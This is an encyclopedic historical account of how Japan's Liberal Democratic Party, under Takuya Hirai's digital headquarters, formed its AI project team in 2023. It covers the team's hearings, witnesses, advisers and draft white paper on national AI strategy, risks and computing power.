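# Takuya Hirai and the creation of the Liberal Democratic Party's project team on AI

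## The party's digital headquarters and Takuya Hirai before 2023

The Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AI ("the AI project team") was a group of legislators in Japan's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) who drew up the party's proposals on artificial intelligence. The party set it up on 3 February 2023, with Masaaki Taira as chair. The team was part of the party's Headquarters for the Promotion of Digital Society ("the digital headquarters"), which Takuya Hirai headed.

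Both men sat in the lower house of the Diet, Japan's parliament. Their party has governed for most of the time since it was founded in 1955, and much of the bargaining over Japanese policy happens within the party before a bill reaches the Diet.

### How an LDP proposal becomes policy

A proposal usually starts with a project team, a temporary group of legislators with a single subject. At the team's hearings, which are party meetings with no parliamentary standing, officials, researchers or companies give a presentation and the legislators question them. The team then writes a draft. After its parent body endorses the draft, the text goes to the Policy Research Council, the LDP organ that must approve a proposal before it counts as party policy. Once the council approves it, the party hands the text to the prime minister or the minister responsible.

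A project team's proposal can reach the prime minister within days of the party's approval. The LDP approved a proposal from its team on pharmaceutical innovation on 30 May 2023, according to Pharma Japan's *LDP OKs Project Team Proposal to Boost Pharma Innovation, Create Command Tower* (2023). The team gave the text to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida three days later, the same outlet reported in *LDP Project Team Submits Proposal to Prime Minister* (2023).

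Such a text binds nobody in government, but it carries weight because of the position of the party organs behind it. The council's chair decides which policies and bills the LDP puts forward, and what the council compiles goes to the cabinet and shapes the budget proposal, according to the encyclopedia article *Policy Research Council of the Liberal Democratic Party*. The party also has a near-veto over legislation because, by custom, the cabinet does not approve its own bills until the LDP's General Council has done so. The article *General Council of the Liberal Democratic Party* traces this custom to a request of February 1962, though historians using the Diet's records have found prior review of this kind in the 1950s. The General Council normally seeks unanimity, and once it approves a bill, party discipline usually requires members to vote for it. A ministry that hopes to pass a law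 therefore has good reason to follow what party committees are writing.

The digital headquarters is part of the Policy Research Council. Its officers on 16 February 2023, as listed in the LDP's *デジタル・ニッポン２０２３* (*Digital Nippon 2023*, 2023), included the chairs of fourteen of the party's standing policy divisions, among them defence, justice, health and fisheries. Digital policy affects all of those fields, and having the chairs as officers connected the headquarters to each of them.

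### From e-Japan to Digital Nippon

The headquarters began as e-Japan, a special committee the party formed in 2001, the year Japan's Basic IT Law took effect. Taroyamada.jp's *自民党デジタル社会推進本部への流れ* (2022), a set of slides from the website of Taro Yamada, an LDP legislator and officer of the headquarters, lists its later forms: an IT strategy committee, a Special Committee for the Promotion of Digital Society in 2019, and the headquarters from September 2020.

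Hirai entered the Diet in 2000, after a career in advertising and broadcasting, and joined the LDP at the end of that year. *HIRAI Takuya*, the official biography from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, lists him as chair of the IT strategy committee from September 2009 and again from October 2013. His first appointment came in the same month that the LDP lost power, and the party stayed in opposition for three years.

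The yearly proposals known as "Digital Nippon" date from this spell out of office. The first, in 2010, was a "new ICT strategy" (ICT stands for information and communication technology), and the 2011 edition dealt with reconstruction after that March's earthquake and tsunami. A party in opposition cannot rely on the ministries to write its policy, and Hirai presented this as an advantage. In Hirai (2012), *ＩＣＴ戦略における電子行政の重要性*, slides on electronic government from December 2012, just after the LDP had won back power, he said the 2010 text was not the work of bureaucrats because it was based on hearings with companies in the industry. He added that the LDP had discussed ICT directly under its Policy Research Council, while the Democratic Party of Japan, then leaving office, had done so within its internal-affairs section, where he thought the ministry's influence was strong. This was a partisan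 pitch to a business audience, and relying mainly on companies instead of officials for information replaces one set of interests with another. The headquarters nevertheless kept using the method he described, hearing from industry before writing its proposals.

Later editions followed the technology and politics of the day. The 2015 edition was about the internet of things and "My Number", the number the state assigns to each resident. The 2017 edition covered data, the 2018 edition covered the government of 2030, and the 2022 edition tied digital policy to Kishida's slogan of a "new capitalism". None of the titles between 2010 and 2022 mentions AI. The series is still running, and the Digital Agency's *Received a Proposal on "Digital Nippon 2026" from the Liberal Democratic Party* (2026) records the handover of the latest edition in May 2026.

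LDP members also formed the core of a cross-party league of legislators. By the LDP's account, the league got two members' bills through the Diet, the Basic Act on Cybersecurity in 2014 and a basic act on the use of public and private data in 2016. Three more bills, drafted between 2018 and 2020, did not become law, but the party says their contents reappeared in government legislation, in the 2019 act on digital procedures and the digital reform acts of 2021. For instance, the last of the three would have set up lists for paying emergency benefits quickly, and one of the 2021 acts created a register of bank accounts for the same purpose.

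### The Digital Agency, from party text to ministry

The Digital Agency, which now runs or supervises the central government's information systems, is the best-documented case of a Digital Nippon proposal becoming government policy. The idea appeared in *Digital Nippon 2020*, which the special committee published in June 2020, a few months into the pandemic. The committee had heard from about 50 companies. Its secretary-general, Karen Makishima (2020), wrote in the magazine of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, that many of them said Japan lagged behind other countries. One complaint she reported was that employees had to travel to the office just to stamp a document with a seal.

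In September Yoshihide Suga became prime minister and made Hirai his minister for digital reform. On the 23rd Suga told a meeting of ministers that he would create a Digital Agency. *デジタル化の推進について* (Tomiyasu, 2020), a briefing by a Cabinet Secretariat official, reproduces the speech. Suga blamed late benefit payments on incompatible systems and a shortage of skilled staff in both local and central government. He wanted the new agency to unify those systems and speed up the spread of the My Number identity card. He planned to have a basic policy by the end of the year and to submit bills in the next ordinary session of the Diet.

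The party now had to work out the details of a plan that the government had already announced. The newly promoted headquarters and its five subcommittees met 27 times between 19 October and 18 December 2020, according to a list in slides from taroyamada.jp. They discussed topics such as how far local governments had standardised their software, why the Patent Office had failed to replace its computer system, and what Taiwan, South Korea and Denmark did differently.

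On 17 November the headquarters adopted a first set of proposals, which Jiji Press's *保険証とマイナンバーカード統合を 自民、デジタル庁に若手登用も提言* (2020) summarised. The headquarters wanted a permanent agency directly under the cabinet, with strong powers and young people from inside and outside the civil service in senior posts. It asked the government to set a five-year schedule of reforms and a goal for ten years ahead by the end of the year. It also asked for health insurance cards to be merged eventually with the My Number card. The party planned to deliver the proposals to Hirai the next day.

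A second set followed in December, with more on security and on how a digitised society should look to the people living in it. On 15 December the headquarters also met with one of the party's cabinet-affairs divisions to review the government's draft of the basic policy and its plans for digital administration, My Number and data. The cabinet adopted the basic policy later that month, and the Diet passed the digital reform acts in May 2021.

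Also in May the headquarters gave Suga a third set of proposals, *Digital Nippon Unlimited 2021*. A headquarters subcommittee led by Yamada had held twelve meetings since February. It heard from companies including Google, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, LINE, Fujitsu and NTT, according to taroyamada.jp's *デジタル社会推進本部 提言* (2022). The Digital Agency opened on 1 September 2021, and Hirai became its first minister.

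The LDP presents the agency as a result of its proposals. The timing fits that claim, since the party's text came three months before Suga's announcement. But the pandemic had made the state's weaknesses obvious, and Suga had political reasons for wanting a visible reform. The personnel link is the easiest to document. According to his official biography, Hirai became chair of a "Digital Nation Special Committee" in October 2019, which is almost certainly the body that wrote *Digital Nippon 2020* under another English name. Within a year he was the minister in charge of carrying out the plan. When he left the post on 4 October 2021, his successor was Makishima, the committee's former secretary-general. The text probably did less to persuade the government than to give its authors a ready programme when they joined it.

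The programme may not have been new. The information-society scholar Shoji (2021), in *デジタル改革における政治的リーダーシップの把握に向けた試論*, argued that Japanese governments had spent twenty years pursuing the same digital goals with the same methods and repeating the same mistakes. The LDP's digital committees were advising on policy during roughly the same period, apart from the party's years in opposition. Shoji proposed judging political leadership by countable measures, such as how long IT ministers stay in office and how many other jobs they hold. Hirai's 33 days as head of the agency after it opened would score badly on the first measure, although he had spent almost a year preparing it.

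### Hirai as head of the headquarters

Hirai was in charge of the digital headquarters by 16 February 2023, the date of the officers' list in *Digital Nippon 2023*. The date of his appointment is less certain. The Prime Minister's Office biography ends with his entry into Suga's cabinet, which it dates to October 2020. (Hirai's own column for IPSJ Magazine, *デジタル庁発足；「DX」から「デジ道」へ* (2021), gives September, which matches the date of Suga's speech.) As minister he received the headquarters' proposals, so he very probably took over the party post between October 2021, when he left the cabinet, and February 2023.

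In the fiscal year that began in April 2022, the headquarters set up project teams in five fields, which the LDP calls a first for the body. Each team was to follow its subject closely and write its own recommendations. Judging by the dates on their officers' lists, the disaster management team came first, on 7 October 2022. The team for Web3, a label for internet services built on blockchains, followed on 27 October, chaired by Taira. The teams for digital skills and digital security followed on 25 November. The AI team's list is the latest, dated 25 January 2023, nine days before the team's official start.

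### Japan's AI policy at the end of 2022

The government had an AI policy well before the party had an AI team. Hirai became minister for both IT and science and technology policy in October 2018, and he held those posts when the government adopted its AI Strategy 2019 the following June. The strategy was largely about people and research. Its best-known target was to train 250,000 people a year, by 2025, who could apply AI and data science in their own fields. The strategy was based on the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which the government had published in March 2019. These were seven general principles, including privacy, security, fair competition and transparency, with no penalties for violating them.

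The government revised the strategy in 2021 and again in April 2022. The 2022 version put more emphasis on adopting AI, which Japan was slow to do, and added a goal of preparing for pandemics and large disasters.

The government preferred guidelines to binding regulation. The communications ministry had issued principles for developers and users of AI, and the economy ministry published guidance in 2021 on how companies might put the Social Principles into practice. In July 2021 an expert group at the economy ministry concluded that Japan did not, for the time being, need a binding law covering AI systems in general. The European Commission had proposed such a law three months earlier. The Japanese group reasoned that statutory rules would become outdated in a fast-moving field and could discourage useful applications, and that existing laws already covered many of the harms. The weakness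 of this approach is that companies face few consequences for ignoring guidelines.

The laws Japan did pass applied to particular fields, and some loosened the rules. An amendment to the Copyright Act that took effect in January 2019 lets developers copy protected works without permission for data analysis, including training AI models, unless the copying unreasonably harms the owner's interests.

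All of these texts predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. The latest version of the national strategy was seven months old at the time.

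## The founding of the team in February 2023 and its members

ChatGPT passed 100 million users within two months of its release, faster than any earlier software. Yutaka Matsuo (2023), an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, gave the figure in a short paper of 29 March 2023 for the government's council on the "new capitalism". He wrote that Microsoft had by then invested a trillion yen in OpenAI and that Google had declared an internal emergency. The LDP also moved quickly and had a list of officers for its AI project team eight weeks after ChatGPT's release.

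The government already knew of the technology behind ChatGPT. Matsuo had described large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text, to the same council on 8 March 2022, a month before the government last revised its AI strategy. Researchers had been discussing OpenAI's GPT-3, an earlier model of the same family, since the summer of 2020. At the end of 2022, ChatGPT made such a model usable by people who had never programmed, and millions of them began using it.

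### Why the party acted when it did

The known explanations for the team's founding all came later. The earliest is in the 30 March draft of its white paper, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (*AI White Paper*, 2023). The team's most concrete complaint there was that the government had no plans for an "AI Strategy 2023" to follow the 2022 version. The Cabinet Office would instead report progress on AI in one chapter of a wider innovation strategy. The team thought the technology was changing too fast for that and called for a new national strategy.

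But this may not be why the party set up the team. The team worded the point as something it had heard from others, and the Cabinet Office gave a presentation at the team's first meeting, so the legislators may have learned of the gap only then.

The team was also worried about Japan falling behind, a concern much older than ChatGPT. According to the draft, about 21 per cent of Japanese companies used AI, compared with 44 per cent of American ones. At CVPR, a leading conference on computer vision, authors in Japan accounted for 1.5 per cent of the previous year's papers, compared with 45 per cent for China and 21 per cent for the United States. The CVPR comparison is a strange choice, because the team elsewhere listed image recognition as a field in which Japanese companies were competitive, and it is weak evidence about language models.

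Foreign governments were spending heavily too. In January 2023, the United States announced a plan to put 2.6 billion dollars into shared computing power and data for AI. The team also cited a 900-million-pound British plan, but Britain announced it in March, too late to have influenced the founding.

The team considered regulation from its first day, when it discussed AI policy in Japan and abroad. The European Union and the United States were working on binding rules, and the team feared that Japan's AI market would become isolated if its rules differed too much from theirs.

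DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news outlet, reported in April 2023 that the LDP had set up the team because it feared the government was moving too slowly. Drawing on the Japanese industrial daily Nikkan Kogyo Shimbun, it described leadership in AI policy as shifting from the ministries in Tokyo's Kasumigaseki district to parliament in Nagatacho. It also said that a policy started by politicians instead of officials set a new precedent. This overstates the change for digital policy in general, as the Digital Agency shows, but is more accurate for AI, where the national strategies had come from the government.

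DIGITIMES also reported that industry hoped the team might persuade the government to pay for AI models and cloud platforms. Building them would take more than ten years and 100 billion yen, which Japanese companies could not afford on their own. The companies' hopes do not prove what the legislators intended, but the team did later ask for public investment in both models and computing power.

In the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (*AI White Paper 2024*, 2024), the team claimed to have recognised the overwhelming impact of generative AI as soon as people began talking about ChatGPT in late autumn 2022. This cannot be literally true, because the team did not exist until February 2023, though some of its future members may well have seen the importance of ChatGPT that early. The team also called its first white paper the "Big Bang" of AI in Japan, although the country had had a national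 AI strategy since 2019.

ChatGPT is still the best explanation for the timing. Japan had had low rates of adoption and relied on guidelines for years without the headquarters forming a team on AI. By January 2023, the headquarters also had four other teams at work, which made it easier to add a fifth.

### The five project teams

The headquarters explained its new structure in *Digital Nippon 2023*, the proposal it published that May. It wanted to track the pandemic, more frequent disasters, changes in warfare and new technology, and to plan about five years ahead. It also expected the teams to press the government to turn their proposals into policy. The table lists the teams' leaders and main requests.

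| Team | Chair | Executive director | Main request in spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster response | Ryosei Akazawa | Taro Yamada | Connect the disaster data of ministries, local governments and utilities |
| Web3 | Masaaki Taira | Akihisa Shiozaki | Change how the state taxes companies on digital tokens they hold |
| Digital skills | Satsuki Katayama | Hideto Kawasaki | Put one body in charge of training schemes spread across the ministries |
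| Digital security | Karen Makishima | Junichi Kanda | Work more closely with other countries and with companies |
| AI | Masaaki Taira | Akihisa Shiozaki | Write a new national AI strategy |

Taira's AI team worked much faster than Akazawa's disaster team. The disaster team met eleven times between 26 October and 15 March and issued its proposal on 28 March, five months after its first meeting. The AI team held seven hearings and had a full draft by 30 March, in just under eight weeks.

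In undated slides on how the digital headquarters was run, the LDP's "reverse mentors" (junior people who advise senior ones) praised it for bringing in experts and letting legislators speak regardless of seniority. But they could not see what happened to an issue after a meeting had raised it, and they found no group responsible for pursuing it. They also objected that the party published very few of the papers. They proposed a standing team to investigate such issues, with a secretariat to invite experts and keep records. The dedicated project teams seem to partly meet this need, but nothing shows that the headquarters created them in response, and the slides may be later than the teams.

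### Who did what

Taira, not Hirai, chaired the AI team, and Shiozaki ran its secretariat. The draft white paper names Taira as chair. Matsuo, who spoke at the team's second meeting, also names Taira as chair and mentions Shiozaki in a later chronology of Japanese AI policy in his slides *生成AIの産業における可能性* (*The Potential of Generative AI in Industry*). The LDP's notice of 11 May 2023, in the machine translation posted by nishio (2023) in *AI web3 White Paper*, lists Taira as chair of both the AI and web3 teams and Hirai only as head of the headquarters.

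*Digital Nippon 2023* lists fourteen officers of the team, twelve from the lower house and two from the upper house. Hirai is not among them. Kisaburo Tokai was the team's adviser and Kenichiro Ueno its deputy chair. Takao Ochi, Yoshihiro Seki and Toshiharu Furukawa were vice-chairs. Keitaro Ohno was secretary-general, and six more legislators, including Kawasaki and Kanda, served under Shiozaki as deputy directors. The list covers only officers, so other LDP legislators may have taken part in the meetings.

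All of the fourteen except Ueno also appear on the headquarters' own list of officers from 16 February. Taira, the team's chair, was one of three deputies directly below Hirai, the head of the headquarters. Taira and Shiozaki had also been running the web3 team since October, and six of that team's twelve officers held posts in both teams.

Hirai's position made him responsible for the body that had to endorse the team's draft. No available evidence shows that he directed the team's inquiry or wrote its text, and the draft white paper does not mention him by name. The headquarters held eleven hearings of its own between 15 February and 28 April, mostly about the state's computer systems. It heard from the city of Kobe and Fujitsu about standard software for local governments, and from mobile and internet companies about government networks. Only one session had AI in its title. It was held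 with Amazon's cloud business on 27 April, after the AI team had finished its hearings, and also covered web3, security and skills.

Shiozaki's title, *jimukyokuchō*, literally means head of the secretariat. In an LDP body, this person usually arranges the meetings and prepares the text. He also presented the team's policy proposals outside the party, at a technology conference in Tokyo in the summer of 2023, according to *We won't build the Battleship Yamato anymore*, nishio's translation of a CNET Japan article. An event page from Nikkei (2023), the publisher of Japan's main business newspaper, lists him under the same title among the speakers at a symposium on generative AI, along with the head of Google Cloud in Japan.

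### Hirai's own views on AI

No first-hand statement by Hirai from early 2023 about AI, its risks or the team has been found in interviews or on party pages. As a former minister for IT and science policy, he probably did comment on ChatGPT in those months, but the available record doesn't include it.

The headquarters issued *Digital Nippon 2023* on 16 May, while Hirai was its head. In the main text, the headquarters expected generative AI to change the structure of society and wanted the government to use it as a new source of economic growth. It opposed uniform rules for new technologies, preferring that the government try sensible uses and adjust along the way. It called for a precise understanding of the risks, warned about how much electricity AI would consume, and asked the Digital Agency to test how government data, including archives, could be prepared for use with AI.

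This text was the agreed position of a party body with dozens of officers, several of whom also sat on the AI team. Hirai led that body, so he presumably accepted the text, but it cannot show which points mattered most to him or whether he wrote any of them.

### The working group

Outside experts helped the legislators sort out the issues and write the white paper. In the draft, the team acknowledged their "great help" and named five people. Three were lawyers at large commercial firms in Tokyo: Hiroyuki Sanbe of Atsumi & Sakai, Jun Okada of Mori Hamada & Matsumoto, and Keiji Tonomura of Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu. A fourth lawyer, Masaharu Koyano, ran the group's secretariat. The fifth was Takuya Kudo of the consulting firm McKinsey. The English version of the white paper omits Kudo and names only the four lawyers.

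On 3 February, Sanbe was a witness at the team's first hearing, where he and officials from the Cabinet Office and the Digital Agency spoke about AI policy in Japan and abroad. He then joined the working group that helped write the team's conclusions. Sanbe's *AI White Paper* (2023), his firm's announcement, describes the draft as including the group's recommendations and lists him under the heading "Authors". The team, however, presented itself as the author and the working group as helpers.

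The hearings were not a fully independent check on the text, since one of the people who gave evidence also helped decide what to do with it. There is nothing improper in a specialist advising first and drafting later, and a few legislators with no AI department of their own needed such help to produce a white paper in eight weeks. But large law firms and consultancies can have clients that would gain or lose from AI rules. The draft does not show which passages came from the working group, so it is impossible to tell how much this mattered.

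Okada was also a member of the AI Strategy Council, the government's expert council on AI, when it began work on 11 May 2023, according to the Cabinet Office. So was Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, who had been a witness before the team but had no part in the working group.

### Witnesses who were not members

In its April report, DIGITIMES treated some of the witnesses as members, writing that Kitano, Joichi Ito of the Chiba Institute of Technology, and "Yoshua Bengio, professor at the University of Tokyo" had "joined" the team. Bengio is a well-known AI researcher, but he works in Canada, and the outlet almost certainly meant Matsuo. The report also wrongly describes ChatGPT as a startup launched in 2023.

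The draft's record of the hearings lists each of the three men at one meeting: Matsuo on 17 February, Ito on 3 March and Kitano on 14 March. The team described them as experts it had questioned. None is on the officers' list or in the working group.

DIGITIMES considered the team significant mainly because these supposed members could bring industry's demands directly into policy. They could still raise those demands as witnesses, but legislators and the working group decided what went into the draft.

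## The hearings with researchers and companies

The AI project team held its seven hearings between 3 February and 23 March 2023. An annex to its draft white paper lists the date, theme and witnesses of each.

| Date | Theme | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | AI policy in Japan and abroad | Cabinet Office; Digital Agency; Hiroyuki Sanbe, lawyer |
| 17 February | Japan's strategy for a new era of AI | Yutaka Matsuo, University of Tokyo; Kazuto Ataka, Keio University and Z Holdings |
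| 22 February | Regulation in a new era of AI | An association of AI contract-review companies; Digital Agency |
| 3 March | The development of AI and its problems; AI risk and governance | Joichi Ito, Chiba Institute of Technology; Kojin Oshiba, Robust Intelligence |
| 14 March | Data and computing power | Hiroaki Kitano, Sony Computer Science Laboratories; Toru Nishikawa, Preferred Networks |
| 17 March | ChatGPT and the companies behind it; personal AI | Microsoft Japan; Koichi Hashida, University of Tokyo |
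| 23 March | World trends in AI | Ren Ito, Stability AI |

The technology changed during the hearings. According to Matsuo's later chronology, Meta released the language model Llama two days after the third hearing, OpenAI released GPT-4 on the day of the fifth, and Google released the chatbot Bard two days before the last. Matsuo and Ataka gave their assessments almost four weeks before GPT-4 came out.

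### What the witnesses told the team

Near the start of its draft, the team quoted one line from each of three named witnesses. Matsuo thought AI would probably affect almost all existing white-collar work. Ataka foresaw a time when people would use machines to the full and produce content endlessly. Kitano said that something comparable to the invention of the combustion engine, the semiconductor or the internet was happening at explosive speed. These quotations show how seriously the three men took the new models, but little else about what they told the legislators. The quotations may also not be typical of what the team heard, because it chose them to open its case for a new national strategy.

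The English version of the white paper apparently credits these quotations to "members" of the team, which is a mistake. In the Japanese text, the team attributed them to experts it had questioned at its meetings, and footnotes give the hearing and date for each. The LDP's summary slides of 13 April also show the three experts' names and institutions beside the quotations.

The draft also reports two opinions without naming the people who held them. Experts worried that Japan was not investing on a scale that matched its national strength. Many also agreed that Japan would struggle, in the short term, to build a competitive foundation model (a large general-purpose model like the one behind ChatGPT) using only its own resources. The team therefore wanted Japanese companies and researchers to start by building on foreign models or working with their makers, while the state kept funding basic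 research at home. The team wrote that it had heard the second opinion both inside and outside its meetings, so it must have consulted people who are not on the list of witnesses.

For the remaining witnesses, the draft gives only a theme, so what they said has to be guessed from their work and the team's recommendations. The theme on 22 February, for example, was regulation, but both witnesses were probably more interested in removing old limits than in discussing new ones on AI. Software that reviews contracts does work close to a lawyer's, and Japanese law largely reserves paid legal services for lawyers, so the association's members had an interest in how the government read that law. The Digital Agency was then searching the statute book for "analogue" rules, such as those requiring paper documents, inspection by eye or a person on site. In *Digital Nippon 2023*, the digital headquarters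 expected the government to abolish about 10,000 such provisions by the end of the 2024 fiscal year.

In its draft, the team complained that new AI businesses often came into conflict with vested interests, and that companies asking for looser rules ran into political friction. It wanted the government to speed up two existing procedures. One lets a company ask in advance whether a law applies to its planned business, and the other lets it run a trial under relaxed rules. The team did not credit these ideas to the association or the agency, but one would expect such witnesses to raise them.

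On 3 March, Oshiba, a co-founder of Robust Intelligence, spoke to the legislators about AI risk. The American company sold tools for testing AI models for failures and weaknesses. His work qualified him to explain how models fail, but his company also stood to gain if governments and businesses took the problem seriously. Joichi Ito, a former director of the MIT Media Lab, spoke at the same hearing about AI's development and the problems it raised.

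Microsoft Japan's session on 17 March was billed as an explanation of ChatGPT, "the AI everyone is talking about", and the companies that had produced it. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and sold access to its models, so it was hardly neutral. The team later recommended making active use of overseas AI platforms, which suited Microsoft, but the shared view that Japan had limited resources is enough to explain that advice.

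Hashida's topic seems to have had the least effect. He had long worked on systems that let people keep and control their own data, and he spoke to the team about "personal AI". The phrase appears in the draft white paper's list of hearings but in none of its recommendations.

### Who was heard

The team heard fourteen witnesses, counting each person or organisation once per hearing. Six came from business, with five from companies (if Sony's research laboratory counts as a company) and one from the contract-review association. Four were academics, three were government bodies (the Digital Agency appeared twice) and one was a lawyer. The business and academic groups overlap, since Ataka was both a professor at Keio and a senior strategist at Z Holdings, then the parent company of Yahoo Japan and LINE.

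Officials spoke at only two of the AI team's seven hearings, which was unusual even within the digital headquarters. National ministries or agencies took part in all nine hearings that the headquarters' disaster team held before turning to its draft. The disaster team needed to know what data the ministries held, which only the ministries could explain, while the AI team wanted to understand a technology that companies and researchers knew better than the government did. Hirai had also praised the method of relying on industry in 2012.

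Three of the hearings dealt with rules or risk. The 22 February hearing was entirely about regulation, while those of 3 February and 3 March also covered other subjects. The other four were mainly about Japan's strategy, the resources needed to build AI, and what companies were doing with it. This balance was reasonable for a team whose main aim was a national strategy, but it left little time for people AI might harm.

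Several groups affected by the recommendations are missing from the list:

- The team quoted Matsuo on white-collar work and expected some workers to have to change jobs, but it heard no trade union.
- It wanted guidelines on how intellectual property law applies to generative AI, but no artist, author or publisher spoke.
- It asked for rules on pupils' use of language models without a hearing for teachers or the education ministry.
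- It recommended support for cities that adopt AI, and no local government appeared.
- It named serious violations of human rights as a possible subject for legislation, but it heard neither a human rights group nor the privacy regulator.

The absence of these people from the hearings matters because an LDP hearing lets outside groups make their case before the first draft exists, and a text is harder to change once several party organs have approved it. The team may have reached some of them outside its hearings, however, and other party bodies deal with schools, labour and copyright.

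OpenAI was absent too, though its product had prompted much of the interest. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Prime Minister Kishida on 10 April, after the hearings had ended. Three years later the party had better access to the leading developers. In the LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (*AI White Paper 2.0*, 2026), the headquarters' subcommittee on AI and web3 quoted Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who had told one of its hearings that the changes so far were only the prologue to an enormous transformation of human society.

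The 2023 witnesses also had some influence beyond the party. The Cabinet Office's minutes of 4 November 2025 list Matsuo as chair of the government's expert panel on AI, and Kitano and Ren Ito as members.

### The risks in the team's draft

In its draft, the team sorted the risks for which foreign governments were considering laws into three classes.

The first covered human rights, health and safety. The team said that criminals might use AI and that people might use it to exploit children and people with disabilities. It also mentioned invasions of privacy and the surveillance of citizens by authoritarian states.

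The team's national security concerns included military uses of AI, cyberattacks, the loss of data and technology to other countries, and disinformation campaigns. It also worried about foreign AI products with hidden spying functions entering the Japanese market.

The last class was interference in democracy. Foreign powers could use AI to influence elections or spread falsehoods about history and culture. The team also described deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) of politicians and officials. In another of its examples, someone could use AI to flood a public consultation on a bill with comments.

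Elsewhere in the draft, the team mentioned errors and bias, including the "plausible lies" that language models mix into their answers. It treated job losses as a matter for retraining, and pupils' loss of motivation as a matter for school guidelines.

The three classes of dangers do not include loss of control over AI, the possibility that an AI system will pursue aims its makers did not intend and that people will be unable to correct or stop it. Nearly all the dangers listed come from people or states misusing AI. Errors and bias arise in the system itself, but the team described them as problems of accuracy and data.

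The omission is fairly easy to explain, because the team's list summarised legal debates in Europe and the United States, where, by the team's account, lawmakers had concentrated since about 2019 on human rights and security. Sanbe, who was both a witness and a drafter, may have helped with the classification, though the team did not say so. Joichi Ito or Oshiba could also have raised loss of control on 3 March without the team taking it up. The draft is much better evidence of what the legislators thought worth acting on than of everything they heard.

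### Computing power, from hearing to recommendation

Computing power is the clearest example of a subject that can be traced from a hearing to the white paper. The team devoted half of the 14 March hearing to computing power and invited Kitano, the head of Sony's research laboratory, and Nishikawa of Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company that develops AI and designs its own chips. Sixteen days later, the draft white paper had a separate section on the subject.

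The team began its argument there with the amount of computation needed to train a model, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations performed while the model learns from data. It cited recent research in which the performance of foundation models rose sharply once training reached between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.

A machine that carried out 10¹⁷ operations per second would take a little over a day to reach 10²² operations and almost four months to reach 10²⁴. The team noted that a single training run often took several months or more, and that developers had to repeat it many times to get a good model.

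Very few organisations in the world could provide so much computing power, and the team thought Japanese companies and research institutes would find it hard to obtain on their own. Many of them wanted to use a very large machine only for a limited period, to find out what they could do with a foundation model. They therefore had good reason to share one, and the team concluded that the state should help to provide it as part of the country's infrastructure.

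Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, a state research body, already ran the AI Bridging Cloud, a supercomputer that outside researchers and companies could use. The team recommended expanding the country's computing resources along similar lines and creating a new arrangement for public and private bodies to share them. It also asked for more support for the semiconductor industry, especially for the design of high-performance chips.

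The final white paper kept the recommendation on shared computing unchanged, and the headquarters included a short version in *Digital Nippon 2023* that May. The hearing very likely helped shape the recommendation, because its theme was so similar and the draft followed so soon. But nothing shows that Kitano or Nishikawa proposed the idea. The only remark the team quoted from that hearing was Kitano's, and it was about the speed of change rather than supercomputers.

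The idea could also have come from elsewhere. Matsuo or Ren Ito may have raised the same problem, and the working group of lawyers and consultants helped write the text. The proposal also closely resembles the American computing plan of January 2023.

The witnesses' commercial interests deserve some weight. Preferred Networks could have benefited from cheaper computing power and public support for chip design, and Sony had uses for AI across its businesses. But the team's basic argument does not depend on trusting either company, because training was expensive and the American and British governments were already paying for large machines. It was harder to tell whether a shared Japanese facility could be large enough to matter, and the team gave neither a budget nor a target size in this section.

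### The later meetings and the reverse mentors

After finishing the white paper, the team met on 7, 9 and 22 June, 18 and 27 July, and 7 and 27 September 2023, according to the reverse mentors' report of October 2023. That is seven meetings, as many as before the white paper, but there may have been others, because the mentors listed only those they attended. They did not record the themes or the witnesses.

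The mentors were ten people in their twenties, including entrepreneurs, researchers and students. The party recruited them in April 2023 and appointed them on 26 May, through its reform body under Secretary-General Toshimitsu Motegi. According to the mentors, no other national party in Japan had tried such a scheme. Between late May and late September they sat in on sixteen meetings of the digital headquarters and its teams. Seven of these were meetings of the AI team and five were meetings of the web3 team.

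Their slides on how the headquarters was run summarize this report. The October date also shows that their criticism cannot have led the party to create the project teams, which had existed for months before the mentors arrived.

All ten mentors contributed opinions, and five of them wrote up the findings on how the headquarters worked. They praised the choice of speakers and the equal treatment of junior members, as they did in their slides, and valued the substantial papers that leading companies brought. Legislators with no background in a subject could learn enough to use it in the Diet. The mentors also liked that the head of the headquarters and others opened meetings by explaining their purpose. The head was Hirai, so this is a rare account of him at work, although the mentors did not say which meetings they meant.

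The mentors' main complaint was secrecy. They could not tell how the headquarters decided on a theme or why it had chosen a particular expert. They also found that useful information stayed inside the governing parties, when even a short summary might have improved debate with the opposition. They warned that the party could appear to outsiders to be hiding its discussions while it pushed its policies through, which people might see as undemocratic.

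The party kept its meetings closed and withheld speakers' names and remarks to encourage lively debate. A junior legislator may be more willing to question a ministry, or admit to not understanding a technology, when nobody will publish the exchange. The mentors accepted this aim but objected to treating everything as equally secret. They suggested different degrees of openness, so that the party could publish papers and the reasons for inviting a witness while keeping the discussion private.

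They also pointed to the AI team as an example for the others because it was already publishing the papers from its meetings. Since the mentors only began attending in late May, this comment is better evidence about the summer meetings than about those of February and March. The published papers preserve what witnesses submitted, but not what the legislators asked or which arguments persuaded them.

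The team's record on openness is mixed in other ways. Its 30 March draft is marked "strictly confidential" on the cover, yet Taira's website hosts the file. The annex to the draft names every witness, but the team did not explain why it chose them. An existing connection may have helped at least one witness, Ataka, who had spoken to the headquarters' disaster team on 18 January, a month before he appeared at the AI team's second hearing. He was an obvious person to ask about data and AI, so the second invitation is not suspicious. But a party that returns to experts it already knows can easily miss people outside its circle, and the AI team's list has several such gaps.

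As a remedy, the mentors wanted the headquarters to publish a line or two about each meeting, stating what it hoped to learn and which field it had therefore chosen an expert from.

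## From draft to party policy, and what became of the team

The AI project team's white paper reached the prime minister 40 days after the draft came out. The draft is dated 30 March 2023, and Sanbe's firm announced it the same day. Two weeks later the team had a final version. It had removed "draft" from the title, and the file name of the summary slides includes the date 13 April and the word "final".

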